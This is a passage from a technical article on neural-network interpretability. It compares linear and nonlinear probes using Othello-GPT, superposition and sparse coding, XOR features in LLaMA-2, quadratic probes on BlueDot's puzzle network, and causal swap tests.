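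| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, linear probes beat the nonlinear color probes at every layer.

The reason is that color is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. (The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no variables is true when exactly one of them is true.) Let $o$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the color is

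$$c = o \cdot t,$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose one direction in the activation carries $o$. A black disc has the value +1 along it when Black is to move and −1 when White is to move, and a white disc has the opposite values. Over a whole game, both colors average about zero along that direction, so a linear probe gets nothing from it, for the same reason that it can't tell whether two copied bits match. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had read ownership and turn separately and combined them itself.

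Most of the linear color probes' 75% accuracy comes from knowing which squares are empty, so it overstates how well they recover color. Discs fill about 53% of the squares on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of every disc at random would score about 73.5%. The linear probes of Li and colleagues scored up to 79.6%, so they must have recovered a little color information.

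The edits also work with the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 when editing through the nonlinear probe. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear board representation in models trained on Othello, and edits along it at certain layers changed the predicted moves.

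The original edits probably succeeded, even though the representation was linear, because each edit concerned a single position, where the turn is fixed. Changing a disc from white to black is then the same as changing its owner, so gradient descent on the nonlinear probe could find the ownership direction without reference to turns. A successful edit through a nonlinear probe therefore shows that the model uses something related to the probe's label, but not that the encoding is nonlinear.

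The original result still stands in one sense, because color has a nonlinear encoding by this report's definition and ownership doesn't. If we swap the ownership direction between a base with Black to move and a source with White to move, the square gets the source's owner but the wrong color. But legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move, so color itself is of little use to the model. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network and note that whether an encoding counts as linear depends on which variable we consider natural. For example, a neuron that holds the square of a distance is linear in the squared distance but nonlinear in the distance.

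Researchers had disagreed about the outcome beforehand. According to Nanda's post, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who coauthored both papers, had expected a nonlinear one.

### More variables than dimensions

Even with the right labels, a linear probe can fail on a variable that the network stores as a direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish between variables that are linearly represented and variables that are linearly accessible. A set of variables $z$ is linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions,

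$$h = Wz,$$

where each column of $W$ is one variable's direction. It is linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives each variable back. When there are more variables than dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the equation has infinitely many solutions for $z$, and no linear map can undo $W$. But if only a few variables are active at a time, there may be just one solution with so few active variables, and a nonlinear method can find it.

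A small case with three variables in two dimensions shows how this works. Let their directions point 120 degrees apart,

$$w_1=(1,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

let each variable take values between 0 and 1, and let at most two be active at once. Every activation then has exactly one valid explanation, and the first variable is

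$$z_1=\max\left(0,\; h_1+\tfrac{|h_2|}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

The absolute value makes $z_1$ a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose a probe is trained to classify whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. If $z_1 = 0.6$ and $z_2 = 1$, the activation is (0.1, 0.87), and if $z_1 = 0.6$ and $z_3 = 1$, it is (0.1, −0.87). Both points should be classified as "yes", but the point halfway between them, (0.1, 0), has $z_1 = 0.1$ and should be classified as "no". No straight line can separate the classes, so there is a probe gap even though the network stores $z_1$ along a single direction.

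Suppose the training data contain only the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), a split that Barin-Pacela and colleagues also use. The weighted sum $h_1 + h_2/\sqrt3$ equals $z_1$ for the first pair and $-z_3$ for the second, so a linear probe with a threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes and the gap disappears. On the new pair (1, 3), the sum is $z_1 - z_3$. If $z_1$ and $z_3$ are uniformly distributed, the probe's accuracy falls to 62.5%, and it detects only a quarter of the cases where $z_1$ is above 0.5. An ordinary nonlinear probe may do no better, because its training data contain nothing from the part of the plane where the (1, 3) points lie.

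Subspace swaps have a similar problem. Suppose only $z_2$ is active in the base, at 0.4, while $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both 1 in the source. Swapping along $w_1$ should set $z_1$ to 1. But $z_3$ lowers the source's coordinate along $w_1$ to 0.5, and $z_2$ lowers the base's to −0.2. The swap adds the difference between these coordinates to the base along $w_1$, so $z_1$ becomes 0.7.

How much this matters in a real network depends on how many variables it stores and how many are active at once. With $n$ variables of which $k$ are active, nonlinear recovery needs on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. Linear recovery to within a fixed error needs at least on the order of

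$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k},$$

a bound from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. For a million variables with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and they point out that a typical activation has 4,096. These figures leave out the unknown constants in the formulas, so they illustrate the difference in scale rather than predict where linear probes fail. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics, since the number of variables that a layer can store in linearly accessible form still grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

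The nonlinear method that Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend is sparse coding. For each activation, it searches for a small set of active variables that explains it:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\; \tfrac12\lVert h-Wz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term measures how badly the chosen variables reconstruct the activation, and the second penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. The method solves this problem separately for each activation, so it doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training, but it needs the directions in $W$, together called the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary, but it replaces the search with a fixed function fitted to the training data.

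Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 variables and random directions. The task was again to tell whether the first variable was above 0.5. In training, that variable appeared only with variables from one half of the set, and in the test only with variables from the other half. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. With a dictionary learned from the data, it was 92% accurate where learning succeeded (up to about 500 variables), compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With many more variables, dictionary learning failed and the linear probe did better. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

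The first variable is always active in the test data, so "yes" and "no" are equally common and 83% is far better than chance. The linear probe lost accuracy but still recovered much of the variable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also give two different explanations for the autoencoders' poor results. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blame the fixed function and say that sparse coding helps even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the updated full text, they report that it doesn't help, and they blame the dictionary.

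The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat linear probes on the raw activations by an average of 0.17 points in both models tested (92.38% versus 92.21% on Pythia-70M, and 95.79% versus 95.62% on Gemma-2-2B). These tests didn't withhold any combinations, because no public benchmark does that for natural language. Superposition could explain a probe gap in a language model, but these experiments don't show that it often does.

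### Linearly readable variables that nothing uses

A linear probe can also mislead when it succeeds. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Marks's 2024 observation that language models often make the exclusive-or of two features linearly readable, even when they have no apparent reason to compute it. A researcher who trained linear and nonlinear probes on such a variable would find high accuracy and no gap, and might conclude that the network represents the variable as a direction and uses it.

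Marks used 1,500 affirmative and 1,500 negated statements about the locations of cities, some true and some false. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The three features were whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. He trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final period, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing.

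The probes read the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it. Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the statement, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the affirmative statements. After that, no linear probe could read "not", but probes could still read its exclusive-or with "Alice".

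The right baseline for these accuracies is 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that detects whether *at least one* of two features is present agrees with the exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they couldn't beat 75% on the exclusive-or. So the effect depends on what the model learned.

Linear probes can't always read the exclusive-or of two features well, though. In a preliminary test on another model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in place of negation, they read each feature with over 90% accuracy but the exclusive-or with at most 75%. In Othello-GPT, linear probes could barely read a piece's color, which is the exclusive-or of who owns the piece and whose turn it is.

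What would make an exclusive-or readable? Let $\mu_{ab}$ be the average activation for each combination of two features $a$ and $b$, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. The two classes of the exclusive-or have the same mean exactly when

$$\mu_{00}+\mu_{11}=\mu_{01}+\mu_{10}.$$

This holds if turning $a$ on moves the average activation by the same amount whatever $b$ is. If the shift depends on $b$, a linear probe can do better than guessing, and it can be almost perfect if the activations vary little along the relevant direction.

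Such a dependence could arise in several ways. Two features may compete for the same attention heads, so the model writes one of them slightly differently when the other is present. The model may also compute many combinations in its early layers because later layers use some of them. Marks gave the most weight to a third possibility, that the probe adds up weak signals from many other features that happen to correlate with "both $a$ and $b$".

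*Compressed Computation* offers a more exact explanation, based on a toy network for computing ANDs. For features that are 0 or 1,

$$a\oplus b = a+b-2\,(a\wedge b),$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or and $\wedge$ is AND. If a network has directions for $a$, for $b$ and for their AND, a weighted sum gives the exclusive-or whether or not anything in the network needs it. In the toy network, the weights that read the exclusive-or from the summed outputs of four groups of neurons are about 2.4 times as large overall as those that read a single input.

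This also helps with a puzzle that Marks raised. Suppose we train a probe for $a$ only on inputs where $b$ is off, so that $a$ and $a\oplus b$ are identical. If both directions were equally strong, the probe would rely on them equally. When $b$ is on, $a$ and $a\oplus b$ have opposite values, so the probe's accuracy should drop to 50%. In practice, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was less reliable. Because the exclusive-or needs larger weights, a probe with a penalty on large weights will mostly use $a$. In LLaMA-2-13B, too, the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" appeared only in directions with much less variance than those for either feature.

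Marks measured what probes could read but did not edit the activations, so his result doesn't show that the model uses any of these exclusive-ors. The AND explanation shows how an exclusive-or could have no effect on the output even if a probe can read it perfectly.

### A test for each problem

If the labels may be wrong, it helps to first split the data by a variable that could be mixed up with the label and train a linear probe on each part. In Othello-GPT, probes trained only on Black's turns or only on White's were nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite. But the split alone can't show that the network stores a different variable linearly. In the toy network where *A* sets the sign and *B* the size, linear probes for *B* also succeed once we split by *A*, again with opposite directions.

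Relabeling distinguishes the two cases. In Othello-GPT, combining color with turn gives ownership, which a single linear probe can read on all the data. In the toy network, combining *B* with *A* gives a label that alternates along the axis (−3, −1, +1, +3), so no single threshold can separate it. Someone who tries enough relabelings will eventually find one that fits by chance, so the task should provide a reason for the new label, such as the symmetry between the players in Othello. The new label should also pass an editing test on new inputs.

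To test for superposition, we can withhold some combinations of variables from training and compare sparse coding with linear and nonlinear probes on those combinations. If sparse coding stays accurate where the probes fail, the network probably stores the variable as a direction that overlaps with those of other variables. If sparse coding fails too, we learn little, because its dictionary may be wrong. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 variables, the learned dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. A linear probe's failure on new combinations isn't enough to show superposition, because the probe could also fail if it had picked up an exclusive-or during training.

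To test whether a network uses a variable that a linear probe reads easily, we can swap the component along $\mu_{00}+\mu_{11}-\mu_{01}-\mu_{10}$ between inputs and check whether the output changes as it would if the network's algorithm used the exclusive-or. This requires a task where the exclusive-or should affect the answer, which "Alice" and "not" don't provide. If the output changes, we would still need to compare the effect with that of an equally large edit along the AND direction, because editing the exclusive-or may also alter the AND from which the probe reads it.

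## How can the shape of a nonlinear code be identified?

Suppose a small nonlinear probe succeeds where linear probes fail, and neither relabeling nor superposition explains the gap. We still don't know what function of the activation the probe computes, which is hard to see when the probe has a hidden layer. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) is a useful test case. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained a network that stores one variable in an unusual way and invited the public to work out which variable it is and how it is stored.

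### The network and the layer

The network predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, labeled number, question, color, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have several features at once ("Should I eat pizza?" is both a question and about food). A frozen sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the text into a vector of 384 numbers, which then passes through five trained layers. Each of the first four ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the last gives a separate probability for each feature. The network is more than 95% accurate. In one hidden layer of 64 neurons, all but one of the features have their own direction.

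BlueDot calls this "layer L" and gives no number. The solvers call it the second layer, hidden 2 or the output of the third ReLU. These are almost certainly the same layer, because several solvers number the hidden layers from 0 to 3, which makes hidden 2 the third. Linear probes also fail only at that layer. In one solver's tests, the best linear probe for country had an accuracy of about 0.99 at hidden 1, 0.43 at hidden 2 and 0.96 at hidden 3.

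A probe can score below chance, as with an accuracy of 0.43, without having found a reversed signal. When a probe's weights are close to zero, small chance effects determine where its threshold falls. In the earlier toy network with two bits on one axis, a threshold at +2 gets 75% or 25% of the points right, depending on which side counts as "on". AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is a better measure here.

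### Ruling out simple explanations

One solver trained a logistic regression and a small network with one hidden layer for each of the eight features. For country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987. For the other seven, both probes scored between 0.995 and 1.000 and never differed by more than 0.001. These seven serve as a control, showing that the linear probes had enough data and training to find a direction where there was one.

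The solver then checked whether country was a logical combination of two other labels. It compared country with the exclusive-or, the AND and the OR of each of the 21 pairs among the other seven features. The best of these 63 combinations matched country on 51.2% of texts, about chance, so the nonlinear probe wasn't recovering country by combining two other features that the activation already held. This test concerns only the labels, though. The network could still store country in a form that is mixed up with another feature.

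Next came two guesses about geometry. The solver assigned each activation to the class with the nearer mean, got 49.5% right, and concluded that the country texts have no single center. That conclusion doesn't follow. With class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the rule chooses class 1 when

$$\lVert h-\mu_1\rVert^2<\lVert h-\mu_0\rVert^2,$$

and the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ terms cancel, which leaves a linear classifier. Its failure repeats what the linear probe had already shown, that the two means nearly coincide. If one class formed a tight ball inside a shell made by the other, this test would fail in the same way. To detect a ball, one has to measure the distance to a single center and put a threshold on it.

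The other guess was that the length of the activation encodes country. Length gave an AUROC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the order reversed, so activations for country texts tend to be shorter. But length depends on all 64 coordinates, including those that encode unrelated features, and it measures distance from zero, which is usually not the center of the data because a ReLU leaves no coordinate negative. The score therefore suggested that distance mattered more along some directions than others.

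### Fitting a quadratic probe

A quadratic probe can find those directions. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, write its score as

$$s(h)=h^\top W h+w^\top h+b,$$

where $W$ is a symmetric matrix of weights on squares and products of coordinates. If $W$ is zero, this is a linear probe. The linear term also lets the probe choose its own center. For example, $-(p-m)^2=-p^2+2mp-m^2$ peaks at $m$ rather than at zero.

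Quadratic probes are a principled next step after linear probes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that a family of probes should give the same results after any such change of coordinates. If the family must also be a linear space of functions with finitely many parameters, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 family, so quadratic probes come next. The proof about models covers only the final layer, but the argument is a good reason to avoid probes that depend on the choice of axes, such as one that squares a few individual neurons.

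Quadratic probes get expensive quickly. A full one has 2,145 coefficients for 64 neurons and about 8.4 million for an activation of 4,096 numbers. The solver first reduced the activations to their eight principal components, the directions along which they vary most, which cut the number of coefficients to 45. The AUROCs for country were as follows:

| What predicts country | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.487 |
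| Length of the activation, shorter meaning "country" | 0.79 |
| Quadratic probe on 2 principal components | 0.86 |
| Dominant axis of the 8-component quadratic probe | 0.944 |
| Quadratic probe on 8 principal components | 0.973 |
| Squared projection on the food direction | 0.976 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 0.987 |
| Quadratic probe on about 12 principal components | 0.99 |

A quadratic probe can fail even when the network encodes the variable. For example, the variable could be the product of three independent bits, each +1 or −1. Both classes then have mean zero, and no pair of bits is correlated in either class, so squares and pairwise products don't help and the probe would need a cubic term.

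### Reading the eigenvalues

Any symmetric matrix $W$ has a set of perpendicular axes $q_i$, its eigenvectors, along which the quadratic part of the score splits into separate squares:

$$h^\top W h=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i^\top h)^2.$$

If the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is negative, the score falls as the activation moves away from the center in either direction along $q_i$, and if it is positive, the score rises. When all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary between the classes is a closed surface such as an ellipsoid. When the signs are mixed, it is a saddle-like surface that is open in some directions. If one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, the boundary is close to two parallel planes, with one class in the slab between them.

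The solver's eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.927, −0.831, −0.519, −0.463, −0.073 and 0.704. Only the last is positive, and it is about a twelfth the size of the first, so the surface is close to a slab. Size alone can mislead because it depends on units. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 divides the coefficient on its square by 100 without changing any prediction. The solver therefore tested the dominant axis by itself. That axis scored 0.944, most of what the full probe achieved.

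Zhu and Khalili explain where the signs come from. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, the best quadratic probe has

$$W=-\tfrac12\left(\Sigma_+^{-1}-\Sigma_-^{-1}\right).$$

When the covariances are equal, $W$ is zero and a linear probe is enough. Along a single axis, a negative coefficient means the positive class varies less than the negative class. In the toy network, the activation has variance 1 when $B$ is on (±1) and 9 when it is off (±3). The formula gives a coefficient of −4/9 and a score of about $1.10-\tfrac49h^2$, which is 0.65 for "on" and −2.90 for "off". This score classifies all four points correctly, even though they are far from normally distributed.

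Neuroscientists read eigenvalues in much the same way. *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*, a study of neurons in the visual cortex, treats eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues as image features that excite a neuron and those with negative eigenvalues as features that suppress it. It found an average of 7.6 excitatory and 5.8 suppressive features per neuron. *Spike-triggered covariance* notes that a related method, which classifies directions by a change in variance, makes sense only for directions perpendicular to the average stimulus that precedes a spike. A similar caution applies to probes. If the class means differ along an axis, the linear term also affects the score, so we can no longer tell from the eigenvalue's sign which way the score will move. That problem doesn't arise for country, whose class means nearly coincide.

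The solver then compared the dominant axis with the directions that the linear probes had found for the other features. The axis had a cosine similarity of 0.874 with food, 0.384 with number and 0.328 with sentiment, and smaller absolute values with the rest. Only food stands out, because the axis lies in a space of just eight dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 in absolute value.

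But 0.874 still corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees, and the squared projection on the food direction predicts country better than the dominant axis does (0.976 against 0.944). This is likely because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* points out that they therefore mix the underlying features when those features are not perpendicular. So it is better to treat a dominant eigenvector as a clue to the right direction than as the direction itself.

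On the food axis, which side of the center a text falls on indicates whether it mentions food, and its distance from the center indicates whether it mentions a country. The two labels are almost independent. Among 1,500 texts, their four combinations occurred 368, 386, 381 and 365 times, so the squared projection isn't predicting country through a correlation with food.

### Is it an exclusive-or with food?

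Another solver described the same code as a "pure XOR with food". To compare the two descriptions, write food as $f$ and country as $c$, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. As with ownership and turn in Othello, the product $fc$ is their exclusive-or up to sign. Let $p$ be the position on the food axis, measured from the center. Apart from noise and scale, the pattern is

$$p=2f-fc=f(2-c).$$

Country texts are at ±1 and the others at ±3, exactly as in the toy network. Multiplying by $f$ gives

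$$fp=2-c=|p|.$$

On a single axis, taking the distance from the center is therefore the same as multiplying by the sign of food. The solver who called the code an exclusive-or did this multiplication on an axis fitted to separate country from non-country texts with the same food label, and it raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. That solver's plots also showed the country texts in the middle of one axis, with non-country texts on both sides.

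With more than one dimension, "exclusive-or" covers other shapes too. Suppose the network adds a vector $u$ for food and a vector $v$ for the product:

$$h=fu+fcv.$$

Country texts are then at $\pm(u+v)$ and the others at $\pm(u-v)$. Both classes have mean zero for any $u$ and $v$, so linear probes fail in every case. The average of $hh^\top$ differs between the classes by

$$(u+v)(u+v)^\top-(u-v)(u-v)^\top=2(uv^\top+vu^\top),$$

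whose nonzero eigenvalues are given by

$$2\left(u\cdot v\pm\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert\right).$$

If $v$ points in the opposite direction to $u$, one eigenvalue is negative and the other is zero, which gives the slab. If $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, the eigenvalues are equal in size with opposite signs, which gives a saddle. When the two vectors also have the same length, the four points are the corners of a square, with country texts at two opposite corners and the remaining texts at the other two.

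The puzzle data don't fit the perpendicular case. If the vectors were perpendicular, the squared projection on the food direction would be the same for all four combinations and couldn't predict country, but it does so with a score of 0.976. The fitted probe also has no positive eigenvalue close in size to its largest negative one. "Exclusive-or" is therefore a correct algebraic description, but "distance from the center along the food axis" is more informative because it also specifies the shape.

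### A line or a plane?

One dimension captures most of the code, but not quite all of it. A solver who described the code as a bullseye trained a nonlinear probe that had to compress the 64 neurons' activations to a chosen number of dimensions before predicting country. Accuracy was 94.7% with one dimension and 97.3% with two, so the second dimension roughly halved the errors. A probe on all 64 neurons reached 96.7%, about the same as with two dimensions.

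In that plane, country texts form four small clusters near the center, and the other texts lie farther out. The direction from the center encodes both food and sentiment. A probe given only this direction predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with 46.3%.

This fits the eigenvalues, since the second largest is also negative. If we ignore the smaller eigenvalues, the boundary is an ellipse whose long axis is $\sqrt{8.47/2.58}\approx1.8$ times its short axis. An ellipse seen edge-on looks like a segment in the middle of a line, which is why the food axis alone does so well.

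The network's country output is also sensitive to changes in this plane. For each text, the solver computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the hidden layer to find which changes to the activation would affect that output most. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they span had an overlap of 0.757 with the probe's plane, where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18.

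### Did the edits change country alone?

The solver who called the code an exclusive-or also used DAS to find a single coordinate at hidden 2. Patching it flipped the network's outputs, which the solver took as proof that the geometry is causal. But the published summary gives no figure for food, and a flipped country output could have several explanations.

Suppose the base and the source differ in food. If both features share one axis, swapping the position on that axis transfers both the source's food and its country. If the network instead keeps the product $fc$ on a separate axis, swapping that axis leaves food unchanged but gives the output the opposite of the source's country, because country is the product divided by the sign of food. Neither swap gives the output the source's country while leaving food unchanged on every pair. Distinguishing the two codes requires scoring food as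 well as country and including pairs with different food labels.

The bullseye solver did measure the other outputs, using a different edit. The solver moved texts toward or away from the center of the plane, keeping their direction and the other 62 dimensions fixed, which should change the country output but not the food output. Moving non-country texts inward flipped the country output 82.1% of the time, and moving country texts outward flipped it 99.2% of the time. Each of the other seven outputs changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

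A fixed steering vector can't do this, because it pushes activations on one side of the center inward and those on the other side outward. Zhu and Khalili steer along the gradient of the quadratic probe instead:

$$h'=h+\alpha(2Wh+w).$$

For the toy network's $B$, with $W=-\tfrac49$ and $\alpha=0.75$, this steering moves +3 to +1 and −3 to −1, which switches $B$ on and leaves $A$ unchanged. In language models, this kind of steering matched or improved on steering with a fixed vector for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy.

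In the bullseye solver, replacing every text's position in the plane with the average position reduced country accuracy to 50.1%, but accuracy on the other seven features fell by at most about two percentage points. Food and sentiment must therefore also be available outside the plane. If the later layers mainly use those other copies, swapping the whole plane between two texts could transfer country and leave food unchanged. Country would then not have a nonlinear encoding as defined earlier, even though no linear probe can read it. Swapping the plane between texts that differ in food and sentiment, and scoring all eight outputs, would test this.

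### From a built network to trained language models

The puzzle shows that a network can be accurate on all eight features even when linear probes fail completely to detect one of them at a layer the network uses. Researchers can also use the puzzle to test their methods on a network where they know there is something to find. But BlueDot built the network to have this property, so it doesn't show how often such codes arise in ordinary training.

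The bullseye solver's measurements suggest that hidden 2 is unusual. Just before the ReLU there, a linear probe can still read country. Almost all of that signal is in 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on these neurons alone reaches 98.1% accuracy. The ReLU sets them to zero, leaving only the distance code already present in the remaining neurons. In the next layer, the most important units for country each respond on one side of a line across the plane, and their sum approximates distance from the center, which makes country linearly readable again. The solver suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe specifically at hidden 2.

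Language models are under no such pressure in ordinary training, and some features of their design may favor linear codes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that architectural constraints explain why linear readouts succeed so often in these models. A code like the one in the puzzle also requires the two class means to be almost identical. Marks's experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggest that such a close match may be rare, so a language model that mixed country with food might still leave a linear trace of country.

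Some evidence suggests that quadratic probes detect more than linear ones in language models. Lee and Kondor used a probe based on a single product of two weighted sums, which can represent either a slab or a saddle. On a task about agreement between tokens, its AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than a linear probe's in Pythia models of different sizes. But the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the agreement.

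Curved codes occur in trained language models. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found representations of position that they could describe either as a family of separate features or as a one-dimensional curve. A search for a single direction can miss a curve even when the encoding is not nonlinear for the purpose of swaps. If the curve lies in a subspace that holds nothing else, swapping the whole subspace transfers the variable and leaves everything else unchanged.

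## How can behavior show that a network uses a variable?

We can tell that hidden 2 in the BlueDot network carries the country feature without knowing how it is stored. The network gets country right on almost every text, and its layers form a single chain, so any information the output depends on has to pass through hidden 2. If a linear search fails to find the feature there, this argument is a strong reason to doubt that the feature is absent, but each step of the argument supports only a limited conclusion.

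### From correct answers to stored information

The argument starts with inputs that differ only in the variable. If a language model reliably continues "The author near the cars" with "is" and "The authors near the cars" with "are", its output depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The test inputs also have to rule out shortcuts, such as copying the number of the nearest noun. That shortcut gives the right verb in many ordinary sentences, so the nearest noun's number has to vary independently of the subject's. Intermediate quantities are harder to test this way. For example, no two addition problems differ only in the carry digit.

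The next step concerns the network's internal state. If every path from input to output passes through one state $h$, the output is a function of $h$. Two inputs with the same $h$ then get the same output, so inputs that need different answers must have different states. *LEACE* makes this point in terms of information: an output can't contain more information about a variable than the hidden states it comes from. For a network that is sometimes wrong, Fano's inequality gives a minimum. If the output names a variable $Z$ with $K$ possible values and is wrong at a rate of $\varepsilon$, then

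$$I(h;Z)\ \ge\ H(Z)-H_b(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log_2(K-1),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ in bits and $H_b(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. For a yes-or-no variable with equally common values and an accuracy of 95%, the state must hold at least 0.71 bits out of 1. If the BlueDot network is that accurate on country, hidden 2 holds at least that much, and a linear probe can use almost none of it.

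This step works only if the state is a bottleneck. In a transformer, the activation at one position usually isn't one, because attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) can carry the variable around it. But the activations at all positions of a layer together form a bottleneck, and so does the single state that some recurrent networks carry from one time step to the next.

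Even a perfect bottleneck doesn't show that the network computes the variable we named. The state may hold only the quantities needed to compute the variable, and later layers may compute the answer directly from those. Or the network may solve the task with a different algorithm.

### A correct answer by another route

In bracket matching, for example, each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, as in ([{}]). One might expect a network to track depth, the number of brackets currently open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets. When the two brackets of a pair were at least 10 positions apart, the networks chose the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time.

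Linear probes could read depth from the activations, but accuracy didn't fall when Sharma and colleagues removed the depth directions in networks trained on harder versions of the task. These networks relied instead on a lookup, in which the second layer's attention at each closing bracket went almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

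Depth is easy to read in such networks because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*, it equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Any activation that keeps these counts therefore makes depth linearly readable, whether or not the network needs it. But Sharma and colleagues also edited the vectors that determine where attention goes and found that the depth and distance directions help to direct the lookup, which is evidence that these networks do not ignore depth.

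### Swapping the whole state

A full-state swap tests whether a site matters. If the output moves toward the source's answer, the site contains information that distinguishes the two inputs and that later layers use. The swap doesn't show which variable caused the change. For example, with 27 + 15 as the base and 21 + 13 as the source, swapping only the carry would give 32, but swapping the entire state just before the output gives 34, the source's answer.

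Choosing a base and a source that differ only in the variable partly solves this problem, but such pairs can't show whether the network stores the variable separately from everything else. A successful swap also doesn't show that the site is necessary because, as Joshi and colleagues stress, another pathway may be able to produce the same behavior. A swap with no effect doesn't show that the site lacks the variable, because later layers may get the variable from another position.

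*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared full-state swaps with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts objects. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps one activation per patch, plus an extra one, the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it was 100% accurate. They then removed an object from an image and swapped single activations between the original and the edited version.

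In the early layers, copying the missing object's activation into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, swapping the activation of an object present in both images changed the answer to the source image's count, which shouldn't happen if the activation describes only that object. Linear probes on object patches in these layers could not read the count accurately. In the final layers, probes on object patches were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the patches' activations had no effect. Likewise, probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

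A weak linear probe at a site where swaps work could mean that the encoding is nonlinear, but Huang and Chang trained only linear probes, and there are simpler explanations. Their probes had to distinguish ten counts, whereas the main swaps only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. If an activation distinguished only those two counts, the probe could still score poorly overall. The probes could also easily overfit, because only 750 of the 1,000 images were for training. With one patch sampled per image, a probe with 768 inputs had fewer training examples than inputs.

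The object patches may also hold only part of the information about the count. In one test, the source image had three objects and the base image had only one of them, a rectangle. Replacing the rectangle's activation in the base with its activation from the source raised the answer from 1 to 2 at two of the middle layers, but never to 3.

The CLS result can be explained without an unusual code. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers. If so, later layers can overwrite whatever a swap puts there. The variable is readable there, but the answer also depends on copies elsewhere.

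### Erasing what a linear probe can read

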